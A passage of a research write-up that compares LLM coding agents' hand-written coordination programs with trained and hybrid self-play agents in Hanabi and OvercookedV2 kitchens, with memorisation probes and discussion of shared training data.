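| Claude Fable 5.1, no guide | 20.55 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, with guide | 21.81 | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| Hybrid based on GPT-6 Astra | 24.28 | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |
| Hybrid based on Claude Fable 5.1 | 24.31 | 23.98 | 20.98 | 21.69 |

With the guide, Claude Fable 5.1's programs scored almost as much with the Will-Hanabi bot as the bot scores with a copy of itself (21.05). No trained agent without the conventions reached 6 points. With the challenge bots, however, Claude Fable 5.1's programs averaged about a point less with the guide than without it, but that difference could be due to chance because there were only six runs of each kind. The guide greatly lowered some weaker models' scores. GPT-5.6 Luna's score with a copy of itself fell from 13.82 to 1.54, probably because it couldn't turn the rules into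 a working program.

The programs still scored lower with their own copies than trained agents do, perhaps because it is hard to write explicit rules for what a long series of hints implies. A neural network can learn this from billions of turns of play, but it can't read a guide. The *hybrid* method combines the two. It trains a network by self-play while rewarding it for agreeing with a coding agent's program:

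*L* = *L*_self-play − λ E[log π(*a*_program | τ)],

where τ is what the player has seen so far, *a*_program is the move the program would make, and π is the network's probability of making that move. The strength of the second term, λ, was 0.2. The network can depart from the program's move when self-play shows a clear benefit, but where several conventions would work equally well, the program's choice decides between them.

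In two-player games, the hybrids had the highest scores with both types of bot and nearly matched the best trained agents in inter-seed cross-play. They scored slightly more with the Will-Hanabi bot than the bot scored with itself. But their lead over the coding agents' programs shrank as teams grew. With the Will-Hanabi bot, the hybrids based on GPT-6 Astra scored slightly more than that model's programs in three-player games (22.91 against 22.72), about the same in four-player games, and less in five-player games (20.03 against 20.91).

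### Better models or a better procedure

Hayler's code agents failed at toy games, while Chirra's coding agents succeeded at much longer ones. Both the models and the procedure had changed, so Chirra and colleagues tried to separate their effects. They tested three models in ten games or kitchens, comparing programs written in a single response, the first programs that coding agents submitted for testing, and the final programs after revision.

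Revision improved the cross-play score over the first attempt in all 30 comparisons, and over the single response in 25. But GPT-6 Astra's single responses already beat the best trained method in all ten settings except Hanabi. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from better models, with testing and revision adding to it. Revision mattered far more for GPT-5.6 Luna, raising its average score in the Grounded Ring kitchen from −346 to 105.

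The two studies also used different games, which matters when comparing their results. GPT-5.6 Sol, which appears in both studies, did poorly as a text agent in the Cat-Dog game, but its programs averaged 129 points across runs in the simpler grounded kitchen, a longer version of the same problem.

The safe option gives up a smaller share of the reward in the kitchen. Pressing the button there takes away a quarter of a 20-point reward, while removing the barrier takes away half of a 10-point one. The model also has two hours to notice that a plan is risky. Chirra's results therefore don't show that newer models have overcome the weakness that Hayler and colleagues found. Running the coding agents on the original nine games would test that directly.

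### Whether the models remembered the answers

OvercookedV2 has been public since 2025, so the models' training data may include descriptions of its kitchens and how to solve them. Chirra and colleagues asked four models to name the six kitchens, describe their coordination problems and draw their layouts.

Claude Fable 5.1 named all six kitchens and earned 66% of the available marks, while GPT-6 Astra named none and earned about 10%. None of the models drew a layout exactly. The two models' programs still scored about the same, with average cross-play returns over the six kitchens in the table of 176 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 170 for GPT-6 Astra. If memorised solutions explained the results, Claude Fable 5.1 should have had a much larger advantage.

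The probes make it unlikely that the models copied complete solutions, but a model can still use knowledge that it doesn't produce when asked. For example, GPT-6 Astra may have learned the general lesson that strangers should press the button without connecting it to a benchmark's name.

Two new kitchens provide better evidence, since the models can't have read about them. In Block Grid, ordinary self-play agents earned 90 points with copies of themselves and 31 with partners from other runs, while Claude Fable 5.1's programs earned 76 and 64. In Pipeline Cook, the self-play agents earned 80 and 36, and Claude Fable 5.1's programs earned 80 and 75.

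Prior knowledge plays a part in Hanabi. The four models earned between 83% and 89% of the marks when asked about the H-group conventions without the guide. That may be why Claude Fable 5.1 could score 14.87 with the Will-Hanabi bot even when it wasn't given the guide. This result therefore doesn't show how the model would do with conventions it has never encountered.

### Shared training data as a source of conventions

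Language models may also coordinate because they learned from much of the same text. Six runs of one model share all their parameters, and models from different companies were probably trained on many of the same books and websites. Treutlein and colleagues objected to a tie-breaking function that every training run shared, because outside partners wouldn't have it. Common training data could break ties in a similar way, as when nearly all of Hayler's programs matched A with 1.

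Two programs that start with the same guess about what a signal means don't have to work out its meaning during the game. This could most easily affect results in the test-time kitchens. Two of Claude Fable 5.1's programs signal recipe 0 at the top in one kitchen and on the left in the other, both natural places for the first of two options. The programs contain rules for adapting to a partner, but an average return doesn't show how often they needed those rules.

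Shared training data can't fully explain this compatibility. When Chirra and colleagues asked the models to maximise the score with their own copies instead, the stronger models' programs had *larger* gaps between self-play and cross-play than the weaker models' programs did. The models' training data was the same in both conditions, so compatibility must depend partly on the instruction to prepare for strangers.

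Every run kept the same task description, so varying the wording of the prompts doesn't settle the question. A stricter test would give each run its own names and order for the ingredients, or a description in another language, and check whether cross-play scores fall. Another would pair each program with a partner that uses the opposite signals from the start. A program that adapts should deliver a few wrong dishes and then recover, which would be visible in its deliveries over time.

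An agent that has absorbed common knowledge may suit human partners better than one that ignores all labels, because people also use shared ideas about what actions mean when they coordinate with strangers. This is untested, since no people played with the coding agents, and Chirra and colleagues caution that their results aren't evidence of safe or effective coordination with humans. A trial with people would be practical, because a finished program runs without waiting for a language model. The test-time kitchens would be a good place to start, since a person's first signal may not be the one assumed in the programs' code.
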